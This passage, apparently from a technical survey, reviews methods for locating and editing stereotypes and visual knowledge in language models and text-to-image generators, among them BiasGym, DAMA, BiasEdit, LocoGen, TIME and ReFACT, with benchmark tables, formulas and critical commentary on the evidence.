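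The researchers also tested removal without the prompt, using 12 heads found only by the search with the invented word. Removing them lowered the rating in Llama 3.1 8B from 1.49 to 1.14, but removing 12 random heads lowered it to 1.22. In Llama 3.2 3B, the rating was 0.91 after removing the selected heads and 1.19 after removing random ones. Removing the selected heads gave a lower rating than removing random ones in all five models, so the search does find relevant heads. But much of the improvement seems to come from disturbing the model, whichever heads are removed. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that stereotypes depend on a localised "bias circuit".

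### Reading StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

Two collections of sentences provide most of the scores in this area. StereoSet, which Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy published in 2021, contains sentences with a gap and three ways to fill it, like the one about girls and boys. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more likely than its opposite, and the ideal is 50. The language modelling score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one, and the ideal is 100. A third score combines them:

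$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \cdot \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

Unedited LLaMA 7B has a language modelling score of 95.5 and a gender stereotype score of 71.9, which gives an ICAT of 53.7.

CrowS-Pairs (Nangia et al., 2020) covers nine kinds of bias with pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. It has no meaningless option, so on its own it can't distinguish a fair model from one that chooses at random. Both would choose the more stereotyped sentence in 50% of pairs.

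Neither stereotype score measures how strong a preference is, and both are noisy on small samples. Xu and colleagues, for example, tested religion on 77 StereoSet sentences. On a sample of that size, a model with no overall leaning would score between about 39 and 61 in 95% of tests.

The table gives stereotype scores before and after editing.

| Method and model | Test | Gender | Race | Religion |
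|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMA, LLaMA 7B | StereoSet | 71.9 → 69.3 | – | – |
| BiasEdit, Llama 3 8B | StereoSet | 72.3 → 49.2 | 65.0 → 53.5 | 60.9 → 51.1 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 62.5 → 52.4 | 62.4 → 50.2 | 73.3 → 54.9 |
| BiasEdit, Mistral 7B | StereoSet | 70.2 → 46.2 | 65.0 → 51.5 | 56.1 → 50.4 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 65.6 → 49.7 | 68.1 → 48.9 | 70.0 → 53.2 |
| BiasGym (heads), Llama 3 8B | StereoSet | 75.3 → 53.2 | 65.2 → 51.8 | 64.7 → 49.9 |
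| | CrowS-Pairs | 60.3 → 49.8 | 59.1 → 51.0 | 74.3 → 51.7 |
| BiasGym (heads), Mistral 7B | StereoSet | 69.8 → 51.8 | 66.3 → 51.9 | 57.2 → 50.8 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 63.0 → 50.4 | 54.7 → 51.3 | 69.5 → 51.9 |

The BiasEdit scores are less impressive than they look, because each edit only has to work on the sentences it was made for. At test time, the editor networks receive a batch of test sentences and produce an edit for that batch, and the score is the average over these edited models. The networks do have to handle new sentences, but the scores measure what work on editing facts calls the efficacy of each edit, not its generality.

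The BiasGym rows come from a fairer test, since the researchers used one part of StereoSet to find the heads and tested on another part and on CrowS-Pairs. Small differences between the methods still mean little, because the two papers' race scores for unedited Mistral 7B on CrowS-Pairs differ by more than 13 points.

All of the weight edits made the models worse in some way. BiasEdit lowered Llama 3's language modelling score on the gender sentences from 95.8 to 82.4, so the edited model preferred nonsense about four times as often. Without the retention loss, the drops were far larger, at 52 to 62 points in GPT-2 medium. Llama 3's accuracy on BoolQ also fell from 70.0 to 65.2 percent, though the other three models lost at most 1.4 points. Xu and colleagues describe the overall impact as little to none, which understates the effect on Llama 3.

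DAMA raised LLaMA 7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, from 26.1 to 28.9 on Wikipedia text. It also lowered the 65B model's accuracy on easy science questions from 73.9 to 67.7 percent. Removing 30 attention heads with BiasGym lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by three points for Llama 3.1 8B and five points for Llama 3.2 3B. When Islam and colleagues instead added a steering vector during generation, MMLU scores did not fall.

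### How far the edits reach

DAMA almost eliminated the stereotype from pronoun prompts in LLaMA 7B, but the model's StereoSet score moved by less than three points. Making "he" and "she" similarly likely after a job title evidently does little to stop a model from linking girls with softness. The edit had more effect on WinoBias, which tests whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The nurse notified the patient that his shift would be ending in an hour." The gap in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it fell from 40.3 to 31.5 points. In the 30B model, the gap fell from 36.0 to 26.7 points, but overall accuracy also dropped, from 71.0 to 63.7 percent. The researchers think the stereotype had helped the model answer many of the questions correctly.

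To test the effect of rewording, Xu and colleagues replaced the key words in StereoSet with synonyms. Unedited Llama 3's gender score was 45.4 on the new sentences, compared with 72.3 on the originals, so most of the stereotype had disappeared before any editing. Either automatic synonyms make the sentences odd, or the preference depends on particular words, as the critics of knowledge neurons would expect. In both cases, the test leaves little stereotype for editing to remove. Mistral's gender score got worse after editing, moving from 48.2 to 58.2. Xu and colleagues report a better result when they swapped the genders, for example by changing "girls" to "boys".

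Limisiewicz and colleagues applied 2DAMA to ALMA-R 13B, a translation model, using prompts in one language and testing the edited model in others. In many languages, a translator must choose a gender for "the doctor", and the model did better when the right choice fitted the stereotype. Edits based on German prompts cut this gap from 26.3 to 15.1 points in Czech and from 10.2 to 4.0 in Russian. English prompts helped less, cutting the German gap only from 30.5 to 28.5. This is decent evidence that the languages share part of the association. However, the gap in accuracy between male and female professions widened in Czech and Russian with every set of prompts.

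BiasGym used five stereotypes to find attention heads: being late, being good at maths, eating spicy food, driving badly and drinking a lot. Islam and colleagues combined the heads from all five and tested them on 45 other stereotypes, such as "Americans are overweight". In Qwen3 8B, the average rating, on a scale that runs to 3, fell from 0.39 to 0.12 with the prompt alone and to 0.03 with head removal as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt alone lowered it from 0.45 to 0.17, and removing heads lowered it only to 0.15. The original ratings were low, which left little room to compare methods.

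*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, HEIMAT, shifted CrowS-Pairs scores for nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance, although it targeted only gender and race. BERT's overall score fell from 60.5 to 51.9. The score of TinyBERT, a smaller version, fell from 58.2 to 46.2, past the ideal of 50. The paper suggests that different biases are linked inside the model. They may well be, but a general weakening of the model's preferences would also move scores towards 50 in every category.

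### When editing a fact shifts a stereotype

Editing biographical facts can also change how models treat people, as Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) found in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*. In one test, GPT-J picked the right field of work for 24 percent of people before MEMIT edited their gender in the model, and for only 7 percent afterward. Editing birthplace lowered the figure from 22 to 12 percent, and editing citizenship lowered it from 18 to 13 percent. Gender edits lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points in Llama 2 and Mistral, but by only 6 in the chat version of Llama 2.

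Some of this is probably the over-generalisation that Liu and colleagues found with ROME, which would be damage not caused by a stereotype. Edits also affected facts about other people. After citizenship edits with MEND, an older method that also uses editor networks, GPT-J became less confident about the citizenship of Black people from African countries and East Asian people from Asian countries. The effect was weaker for citizens of North American countries.

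Text generated by the edited models is better evidence of stereotyping. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of texts generated by GPT-J before and after MEMIT edits. They found significantly more sexism after gender edits, and more xenophobia and racism after citizenship edits. Most of the gender edits changed men to women, and most of the citizenship edits moved people from Europe to Asia, the Middle East or Africa. After one edit, the model's output called the physicist Arthur Schawlow "a female cat". Halevy and colleagues point out that correcting a model's record of a transgender woman would require this kind of gender edit.

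## Where image generators hold visual knowledge

Causal tracing in a language model measures the probability of one answer, such as "Seattle". An image generator gives no such probability, and it runs its denoiser many times to produce a picture. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The results looked quite different from those for GPT models, and a second method soon gave results that seemed to contradict them.

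### Tracing a picture

Given the prompt "Airplane in the style of Van Gogh", the researchers add random noise to the word vectors for "Van Gogh", as they would in a language model, and the style disappears. At every denoising step, they then replace one layer's output with its output from the run with the original prompt, while keeping the noise in the word vectors. If the picture looks like a Van Gogh again, they call the layer a causal state.

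They counted 70 layers in the U-Net and tested each one. Besides cross-attention layers, these include self-attention layers (in which image positions attend to one another), feed-forward layers, and ResNet blocks (which combine each position with its neighbours).

To judge the images automatically, they used the CLIP score, which measures how well CLIP's vector for an image matches its vector for a caption. For a layer *a* and a caption *c*, the indirect effect is

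$$\text{IE}(a) = \text{CLIP}\big(x_{\text{restored}(a)}, c\big) - \text{CLIP}\big(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c\big)$$

The second term is the same for every layer, so the researchers compared layers by the first term alone. Images that matched the caption scored only slightly higher than images that didn't, so they needed human judgements to set a cut-off. For ten prompts per attribute, people marked which restored images were faithful to the caption. The researchers set the cut-off at the lowest average score among the layers that worked for all ten prompts. They then applied it to 1,344 prompts about objects, artistic style, colour and action, so whether a layer counts as causal depends a good deal on a few hand-marked images.

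Basu and colleagues found causal states throughout the U-Net, most densely in the half that upsamples the latent, and their locations varied by attribute. The first self-attention layer could restore style but no other attribute. An early ResNet block restored objects, an early feed-forward layer restored colour, and the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored actions such as running. Cross-attention otherwise seemed to matter little, and they concluded that much of the knowledge is in the ResNet and self-attention layers.

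In a further test, they replaced the whole caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Restoring a single ResNet block still brought the object back. The later layers had no usable text, so the restored activations must already have contained the object.

The results for the text encoder were much simpler. Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Of these 24 layers, only the first attention layer could restore the image, at the last token of the corrupted words, whichever attribute the researchers had corrupted. The same was true of the first attention layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1's larger CLIP encoder. In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, feed-forward layers in the middle of the network matter most at the subject's last token.

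The difference may come partly from the test, because Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time and Basu and colleagues restored only one. Restoring the first layer improves the input to every later layer, while restoring a later layer corrects only what that layer adds to a vector the noise has already corrupted. The first layer would then stand out even if later layers also contributed a lot.

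Editing gives the result some independent support. Changing the weights of the first attention layer removed styles and objects from the images, while the same kind of change in the 11 later attention layers had little effect. So the layer that tracing identified was also the most effective attention layer to edit, unlike in the experiments by Hase and colleagues on GPT-J. But this comparison left out the encoder's feed-forward layers.

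### Newer models break the pattern

Several of the same researchers then repeated the tracing on other generators in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024). The generators included SD-XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and DeepFloyd IF, which uses the language model T5 as its text encoder. Only about 5 percent of the U-Net's layers were causal in SD-XL, and no U-Net layer had a strong effect in DeepFloyd.

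The single causal state in the text encoder also disappeared in both models. The researchers suggest that it arises only when a model uses a single CLIP encoder. SD-XL combines two, so when a layer in one is restored, the other probably still supplies damaged vectors. If so, the failure in SD-XL reflects a limit of restoring one layer at a time more than a difference in how the model stores knowledge. In T5, unlike CLIP, tokens attend to later words as well as earlier ones, so information about "Van Gogh" can spread across the whole prompt and no single token has to carry it.

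### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Tracing had become hard to use, so Basu, Rezaei and colleagues proposed another method, LocoGen. It damages nothing. Most of the U-Net's cross-attention layers receive the original prompt, and a few adjacent ones receive a different prompt. To find the layers that control Van Gogh's style, for example, the search works as follows:

1. Choose a number *m* and a window of *m* adjacent cross-attention layers.
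2. Generate images with the vectors for "a painting" going into the window and those for "a house in the style of Van Gogh" going into all the other layers.
3. Compute the CLIP score between the images and the original prompt, averaged over many prompts. A low score means that the style has gone.
4. Move the window along the network and keep the position with the lowest score.

The search starts with a small window and widens it until some position passes a set threshold. For facts, the replacement prompt contains the new answer, such as "Joe Biden" for "the President of the United States". The goal is then to find the window with the highest score for that answer.

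A model with *M* cross-attention layers has only *M* − *m* + 1 windows of *m* consecutive layers. SD-XL has 70 such layers, so a window of five has 66 possible positions, compared with about 12 million possible sets of five layers. Because LocoGen searches only these windows, it can't find two controlling layers that lie far apart.

The table gives the first layer of the best window for each kind of knowledge.

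| Model | Cross-attention layers | Layers in window | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 3–5 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | 3 | 12 or 16 | varies | 6 or 12 |

In the three models with 16 layers, all the windows start near the middle of the U-Net, where the latent is smallest. DeepFloyd is the exception to the approach, because the location depends on the prompt as well as the kind of knowledge. Changing layer 6 affects its images of the British monarch, while changing layer 12 affects those of the US president. For style, the layer is 12 for Van Gogh and 16 for Monet.

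OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on pictures from Midjourney, another image generator. Its locations for visual knowledge exactly match those of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers take this to mean that locations depend more on a model's architecture than on its training data. But further training usually starts from the old weights and may have left the layers' roles unchanged. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a better comparison because it has a similar U-Net but a different text encoder, and its locations for objects and facts differ from those in 1.5.

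To test the swap, five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, each with one made normally and one made with the swapped prompt, and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The headline result is that 92.6 percent of ratings were above 1, but a rating above 1 requires only some visible change. Ratings of 4 or 5 made up 87 percent for facts, 62 percent for objects and only 38 percent for style. So LocoGen finds layers that matter for style, but a change there often leaves some of the style in the picture.

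Basu, Rezaei and colleagues also looked inside the located layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ranked the 1,280 numbers in each key and value vector by how much each differed between prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off the top 50 or 100 weakened the artist's style. Switching off more weakened it further but also lowered image quality, probably because the same numbers help represent other things.

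### Why the two methods disagree

Cross-attention must be important, since it is the prompt's only route to the image, both in Stable Diffusion's U-Net and in the transformers examined in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026). Changing the text that goes into two cross-attention layers can replace one president with another in the image, even though cross-attention scored as mostly unimportant in tracing.

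The methods ask different questions. Let *S* be the CLIP score for the original caption, *c* the original prompt, $\tilde c$ the prompt with noise, and *c′* the replacement prompt. Tracing measures an indirect effect:

$$\text{indirect}(a) = S\big(\tilde c,\ \text{with } a \text{ from the clean run}\big) - S(\tilde c)$$

For style and objects, LocoGen looks for the window *C′* that causes the largest loss:

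$$\text{direct}(C') = S(c) - S\big(c,\ \text{with } c' \text{ going into } C'\big)$$

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues call this a direct effect, which is a slightly loose use of the term. In causal mediation analysis, a direct effect is usually the part of the total effect that bypasses the component under study, but here the change passes through every later layer and denoising step.

When tracing restores one cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion, the other 15 still receive the noisy prompt and continue to steer the picture away from Van Gogh's style. Much of that style disappeared only after LocoGen changed two adjacent layers, so restoring one was probably never going to be enough to bring it back. A fairer test would restore two or three adjacent cross-attention layers together.

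A ResNet block's output contains whatever the earlier cross-attention layers have contributed. It also depends on the half-finished image, which shows the vase by the later steps of the clean run. Copying the block's output into the corrupted run at every step therefore copies much of the vase itself. This explains why the object returned even when all the later layers received pure noise instead of text. The experiment is good evidence that these activations contain the object, but it gives little reason to think that the block's weights store what vases look like.

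LocoGen doesn't show where the model stores its knowledge either. If replacing "Van Gogh" with "a painting" at layers 8 and 9 removes the swirls, those layers may store the knowledge of how to paint swirls, or later layers may store it and no longer receive the signal to use it. Either way, changing the input to layers 8 and 9 changes the image, which is enough for someone who only wants to change what the prompt produces.

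The distinction matters in practice. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) studied training pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorized. Deleting the weights located by one method reduced the share of these pictures that the model would reproduce from 98 to 20 percent, but specially optimized text vectors raised it to 99 percent. The deletion had mostly broken the link between the usual prompt and the picture.

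### Details the prompt leaves open

LocoGen works on things that the prompt names, such as Van Gogh, but stereotypes usually appear in details the prompt leaves unspecified. Changing "a photo of a person" to "a photo of a man" may engage different parts of the model from those that determine the person's gender when the prompt doesn't specify it.

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generated many pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the same prompt, "a photo of a person". They used a classifier to label each picture as a man or a woman, then trained linear classifiers to predict that label from the activations at each layer and denoising step. The predictions were clearly more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and most accurate near the middle of the U-Net.

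To test whether the model uses this information, they steered it by adding to its activations a vector along the direction that best separates the groups. They measured success by the distance between the mix of people in the images and a target mix, where 0 is a perfect match. They also tried fine-tuning each kind of layer.

| Change to Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
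| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering worked much better after self-attention for all three attributes. Zaleska and colleagues conclude that the model makes these choices in self-attention. They hypothesize that the random starting noise contains weak and conflicting hints, such as a certain hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, and that self-attention turns them into one consistent person.

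The fine-tuning results don't fit this well. Fine-tuning cross-attention worked better than fine-tuning self-attention for age and race, but neither changed the mix much. As in language models, the best place to intervene seems to depend on the kind of intervention.

The evidence that unstated choices use a separate mechanism is also mixed. A classifier predicted from the model's activations whether a woman in an image had been requested in the prompt or produced by default, with 71 percent accuracy. For men, accuracy was 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But explicit and open prompts contain different words, and that alone could make the activations differ. Steering vectors learned from explicit prompts also reduced the gender gap about as well as those learned from the open prompt (0.087 against 0.089), which would be unexpected if the two mechanisms were very different.

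Results for "a person" may also not carry over to prompts that evoke stereotypes. "A person" is a nearly neutral prompt, so the noise can do much to determine the gender in the image. The text vectors for "a CEO" may already lean male, and cross-attention would then have more influence on the result.

The choice of layers did matter in SD-XL. Zaleska and colleagues tried to steer 100 pictures for the prompt "a photo of the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 of 70 self-attention layers with the most accurate classifiers succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 succeeded 91 percent of the time but changed the rest of the picture much more.

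### Locating knowledge in diffusion transformers

Swapping prompts is harder in models with joint attention, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, because the text vectors change from block to block. Vectors taken directly from the text encoder would not match those that block 10, for example, normally receives.

Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, solved this by recording instead of injecting. They wanted to find the layers that control writing inside a picture, such as the word on a sign. They ran the model on a prompt with one word, saved the text keys and values at every layer, then pasted those from a single layer into a run with a different word.

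One of the 24 layers in Stable Diffusion 3 stood out. The simpler injection method identified one of 22 layers in DeepFloyd and three of 70 in SD-XL. In each model, these layers hold less than 1 percent of the parameters. When the replacement prompt also described a different scene, the picture kept its original scene and only the writing changed to match the new prompt, so these layers seem quite specialized.

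But the control was far from complete. Staniszewski and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 how well the letters in the picture matched each word. In Stable Diffusion 3, pasting in the one layer cut the match with the old word from 0.54 to 0.27 but raised the match with the new word only from 0.23 to 0.33.

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for a measure that would work in both designs and wouldn't require a separate trial for each window of layers. They used the attention contribution, which is the size of what one text token adds to one image token in a given layer:

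$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\; v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \right\|_2$$

Here *i* is an image token, *j* is a text token and *h* is one of the layer's *H* attention heads. The attention weight $\text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}$ determines how much image token *i* takes from text token *j*, $v^h_j$ is the text token's value vector, and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. The double bars stand for the length of the resulting vector. The formula includes more than the attention weights because a token can get a lot of attention and still contribute little if its value vector is short.

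For a prompt such as "the Batman walking through a desert", they averaged the contribution of the tokens for "the Batman" over all image tokens, and then over many prompts and random seeds, to get one score per block. To check the *K* highest-scoring blocks, they replaced the text going into those blocks with a neutral version, "a character walking through a desert". For FLUX, they ran both prompts and copied the text vectors from the neutral run into the chosen blocks.

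The check is necessary because a large contribution at some layer may not affect the final picture. The formula can also miss things. PixArt-α, one of the models tested, encodes prompts with T5, so other words in the prompt may carry some of the information about Batman. In FLUX, the token's vector has already absorbed some information from the image before it reaches the later blocks.

LOCK, a set of 62,400 prompts built to test the method, covers six kinds of knowledge: 1,108 artistic styles, 50 kinds of sensitive content, 40 animals, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities and 20 famous places. Styles account for 89 percent of the prompts. None of the six is a social association, so the results don't show where a model stores stereotypes.

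Knowledge was distributed differently in the three models. In SANA, a small set of blocks ranked highest for nearly everything. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, knowledge was more spread out, although some blocks repeatedly ranked highly. In FLUX, which has 57 blocks, the spread depended on the kind of knowledge. Changing the text in just two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, and characters, places and celebrities all disappeared more readily than animals did. One possible reason is that a model can draw a generic character without any knowledge of Batman, but it uses much of its knowledge of panthers to draw other animals too.

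The number of blocks that hold an artist's style varied within a single model. In PixArt-α, using a neutral prompt in the top four blocks removed the styles of about 80 percent of the artists, as judged by a model that compares styles. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's took about 12. Zarei and colleagues suggest that simple, abstract styles occupy fewer blocks than detailed, heavily textured ones. Their evidence is thin, because it comes from giving GPT-4o the groups of artists and asking whether they had anything in common. Still, the difference between Picasso and Van Gogh is a good reason not to speak of "the style layers" of a model.

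An exhaustive search over every run of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α, similar to LocoGen's, lowered the style score by 0.081. The attention method lowered it by 0.070 in about one twenty-eighth of the time, which seems a good tradeoff for most purposes. Both drops are modest compared with the starting score of 0.848, which fits the finding that six blocks aren't enough for some artists.

### Training only the located blocks

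If a few blocks control a style, training only those blocks might be enough to remove it. Zarei and colleagues tested this on the 30 artists that PixArt-α imitates best. They paired prompts that asked for an artist's style with pictures the model had made for neutral prompts such as "a painting", and trained the model on these pairs so that it learned to treat both kinds of prompt alike. They trained all 28 blocks in one version and only the five with the highest scores in the other.

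The two versions removed the styles about equally well, but training five blocks did less damage to other styles and to general image quality, ran 15 to 20 percent faster and used about 30 percent less memory. For teaching the model to draw a particular dog from a few photographs, training nine blocks worked better than training all of them. The model followed the prompt more closely and changed other dogs less.

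These results show that training a few blocks is enough, but not that it has to be these particular blocks. The comparison was with training the whole model, and training less of a network often causes fewer unintended changes, wherever the trained part is. Training five random blocks would have been a better comparison, especially given that Wang and Veitch found that random attention heads in a language model could do as well as carefully selected ones. The comparison with random layers in SD-XL suggests that location matters in image generators, but it involved steering rather than training.

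### From blocks to features

A single block of a diffusion transformer may handle Van Gogh, Batman and panthers, so some newer methods look for features instead of blocks. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one set of features for all denoising steps and all the U-Net blocks it studies. To locate a concept, it measures each feature's share of a block's total activity on prompts with the concept and on matched prompts without it, then keeps the ten features with the largest difference. Because the blocks share one set of features, researchers can see whether a concept uses the same ones in different blocks.

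*DifFRACT* (2026) trains transcoders on FLUX.1. These are networks that imitate a layer using a small number of active features. It then measures how much one feature contributes to another. This method could separate the features that pass on a request for Van Gogh from those that turn it into brushstrokes, which would help answer the question LocoGen leaves open.

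## Rewriting what an image generator assumes

ROME inserts a new fact into a language model by searching for a vector that makes the model give the new answer. Editing an image generator often doesn't require this search. Stable Diffusion draws red roses by default, but it can already draw blue ones, so the vectors for "blue roses" can be the target of the edit. In 2023, Orgad and colleagues used this idea to build TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), which they believed was the first model-editing method for text-to-image generators. By the end of 2024, at least five other methods made similar changes, mostly in other parts of the model.

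### How TIME works

The user supplies a source prompt that leaves a detail open ("a pack of roses") and a destination prompt that states it ("a pack of blue roses"). The edit then takes five steps.

1. The text encoder turns each prompt into one vector per token. Call the source vectors $c_1, \dots, c_l$.
2. For each source token, TIME finds the vector of the same word in the destination prompt and calls it $c_i^*$. It discards the vector for "blue", which has no partner. The word still has an effect, because the encoder has already mixed it into the vector for "roses".
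3. In each cross-attention layer, the old matrices turn the destination vectors into target keys and values, $k_i^* = W_K c_i^*$ and $v_i^* = W_V c_i^*$.
4. TIME looks for new matrices that give these targets when they receive the source vectors, without moving far from the old matrices. For the value matrix, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{l} \|W' c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \lambda \|W' - W\|_F^2$$

5. The last term adds up the squared changes to every number in the matrix, and λ sets how much they count. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best matrix directly:

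$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_{i} v_i^* c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_{i} c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists for any λ above zero, so there is exactly one solution. The key matrix has the same formula with $k_i^*$ in place of $v_i^*$.

In CLIP's text encoder, a token can't attend to later ones, so the vectors for "a pack of" are the same in both prompts. For these words, the loss only penalizes change. Orgad and colleagues also include three rewordings of each pair, beginning with "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of". TIME solves for each of the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately. The edit changes 2.2 percent of the denoiser's parameters and takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

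The formula is a close relative of MEMIT's. Stack the source vectors in a matrix *C* and the targets in $V^*$, and it becomes

$$W' = W + (V^* - WC)\,C^\top\big(\lambda I + CC^\top\big)^{-1}$$

TIME uses $\lambda I$ where MEMIT uses a matrix $C_0$ computed from ordinary text. $C_0$ records which directions other inputs use, so MEMIT can avoid them, while TIME treats every direction alike.

### A two-dimensional example

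Suppose that token vectors have only two numbers and that *W* is the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. The source token is $c = (1, 0)$ and the target value is $v^* = (0, 1)$. The formula then gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} & 0 \\ \frac{1}{1+\lambda} & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Output before | Output at λ = 0.1 | Output at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited token (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.91, 0.09) |
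| Neighbour (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.07, 1.33) | (0.73, 0.67) |
| Orthogonal token (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

At λ = 0.1, the edited token ends up close to its target, but the edit moves the neighbour with it. At λ = 10, both tokens barely move. The orthogonal token doesn't move at any value of λ.

With one source token, the output for any input *x* changes by

$$W'x - Wx = \frac{c \cdot x}{\lambda + c \cdot c}\,(v^* - Wc)$$

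The neighbour's dot product with *c* is 0.8, so it moves 80 percent as far as the edited token at every value of λ. Raising λ weakens the edit for neighbours and paraphrases alike. If "puppy" and "wolf" have the same dot product with "dog", an edit that makes dogs green pushes both of them towards green by the same amount. Orgad and colleagues show this with an edit that put cows on a beach. As they raised λ, the beach disappeared from pictures of goats, as it should, but also from paintings of cows.

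The values of λ in the example don't carry over to a real model, because λ matters only relative to $c \cdot c$, which is 1 in the example and presumably far larger for real tokens. On eight validation edits, generality was 67.8 percent at λ = 0.1, 65.9 percent at 10, 57.0 percent at 1,000 and 33.1 percent at 100,000. Specificity rose from 65.4 percent at λ = 0.1 to 68.0 percent at 1,000 and 74.5 percent at 100,000. Generality therefore fell much more than specificity rose, although eight edits are too few for the small differences to mean much.

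### TIME on its own test set

Orgad and colleagues wrote 147 edits for their test set, TIMED. They kept the 104 for which unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the new attribute in at least 80 percent of images when the prompt specified it. Each edit comes with five related prompts whose images should change and five neighbouring prompts whose images shouldn't. They generated 24 images per prompt.

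TIME scored 88.1 percent for efficacy, compared with 10.5 percent for the unedited model. Its generality was 69.0 percent. Specificity, the share of neighbouring pictures that CLIP classified correctly, fell from 90.1 percent to 68.3 percent. When the researchers asked the unedited model for the new attribute, it scored 98.1 percent on the edited prompts and 94.7 percent on the related ones.

Editing hardly changed general image quality. FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs (lower is better), went from 12.67 to 12.10. But the researchers spread 30,000 everyday captions over the 104 edited models, so each model drew only about 289 images. Few of those can have involved the edited object, so the test rules out little beyond general damage.

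TIME works best for things the model already draws well. Across edits, its success correlated at 0.73 with how well the unedited model followed the explicit prompt. Its edits are also hard to combine. Summing over 82 edits in one formula, with λ raised to 1,000, gave 89 percent efficacy and 75 percent generality, but specificity dropped to 47 percent.

For comparison, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder towards the same target keys and values. This took ten minutes, often produced incoherent images, and balanced generality and specificity much less well than TIME. The best harmonic mean of the two was 52 percent, against 67 percent for TIME on the same validation edits. These results do not necessarily mean that the text encoder is the wrong place to edit.

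### Editing the text encoder

Two of the same researchers soon got better results there with a different method. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) applies a version of ROME to CLIP's text encoder. It edits the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, a choice based on the view in language-model research that these layers store facts while attention moves information around. The edit changes 0.24 percent of the whole model's parameters.

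To make "The Prince of Wales" produce Prince William instead of Prince Charles, ReFACT first computes a key as ROME does, by averaging the activations at the last token of "The Prince of Wales" over several prompts. The search for a value had to be new, because ROME's own search worked poorly in CLIP. ReFACT uses the vector at the marker that ends the text, which is the only token that can gather information from the whole prompt. Write $E(x)$ for that vector and $E_v(s)$ for the version that results when *v* replaces the layer's output in the edited prompt *s*. ReFACT then finds

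$$v^* = \arg\min_v \frac{\exp d\big(E_v(s), E(x_1)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp d\big(E_v(s), E(x_j)\big)}$$

where *d* is distance, $x_1$ is the target "Prince William", and the other texts are "Prince Charles" and unrelated captions such as "A cat". The best *v* brings the edited prompt close to the target and keeps it away from everything else. ROME's closed-form formula then writes the new pair into the matrix. The search makes ReFACT much slower than TIME, at up to two minutes per edit.

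On TIMED, Arad and colleagues measured 98.2 percent efficacy and 88.0 percent generality for ReFACT, against 83.2 and 64.1 percent for TIME. Specificity was only slightly higher, at 79.2 against 76.0 percent. They also built RoAD, a set of 100 edits to people's roles and to the appearance of things. On RoAD, ReFACT scored 93.4, 86.8 and 95.4 percent for efficacy, generality and specificity, while TIME scored 52.2, 42.7 and 75.4 percent. This comparison puts TIME at a disadvantage because its token matching needs a destination prompt that repeats the source prompt and adds to it, as "a pack of blue roses" does. "Prince William" doesn't repeat "The Prince of Wales", so the researchers had to adapt TIME.

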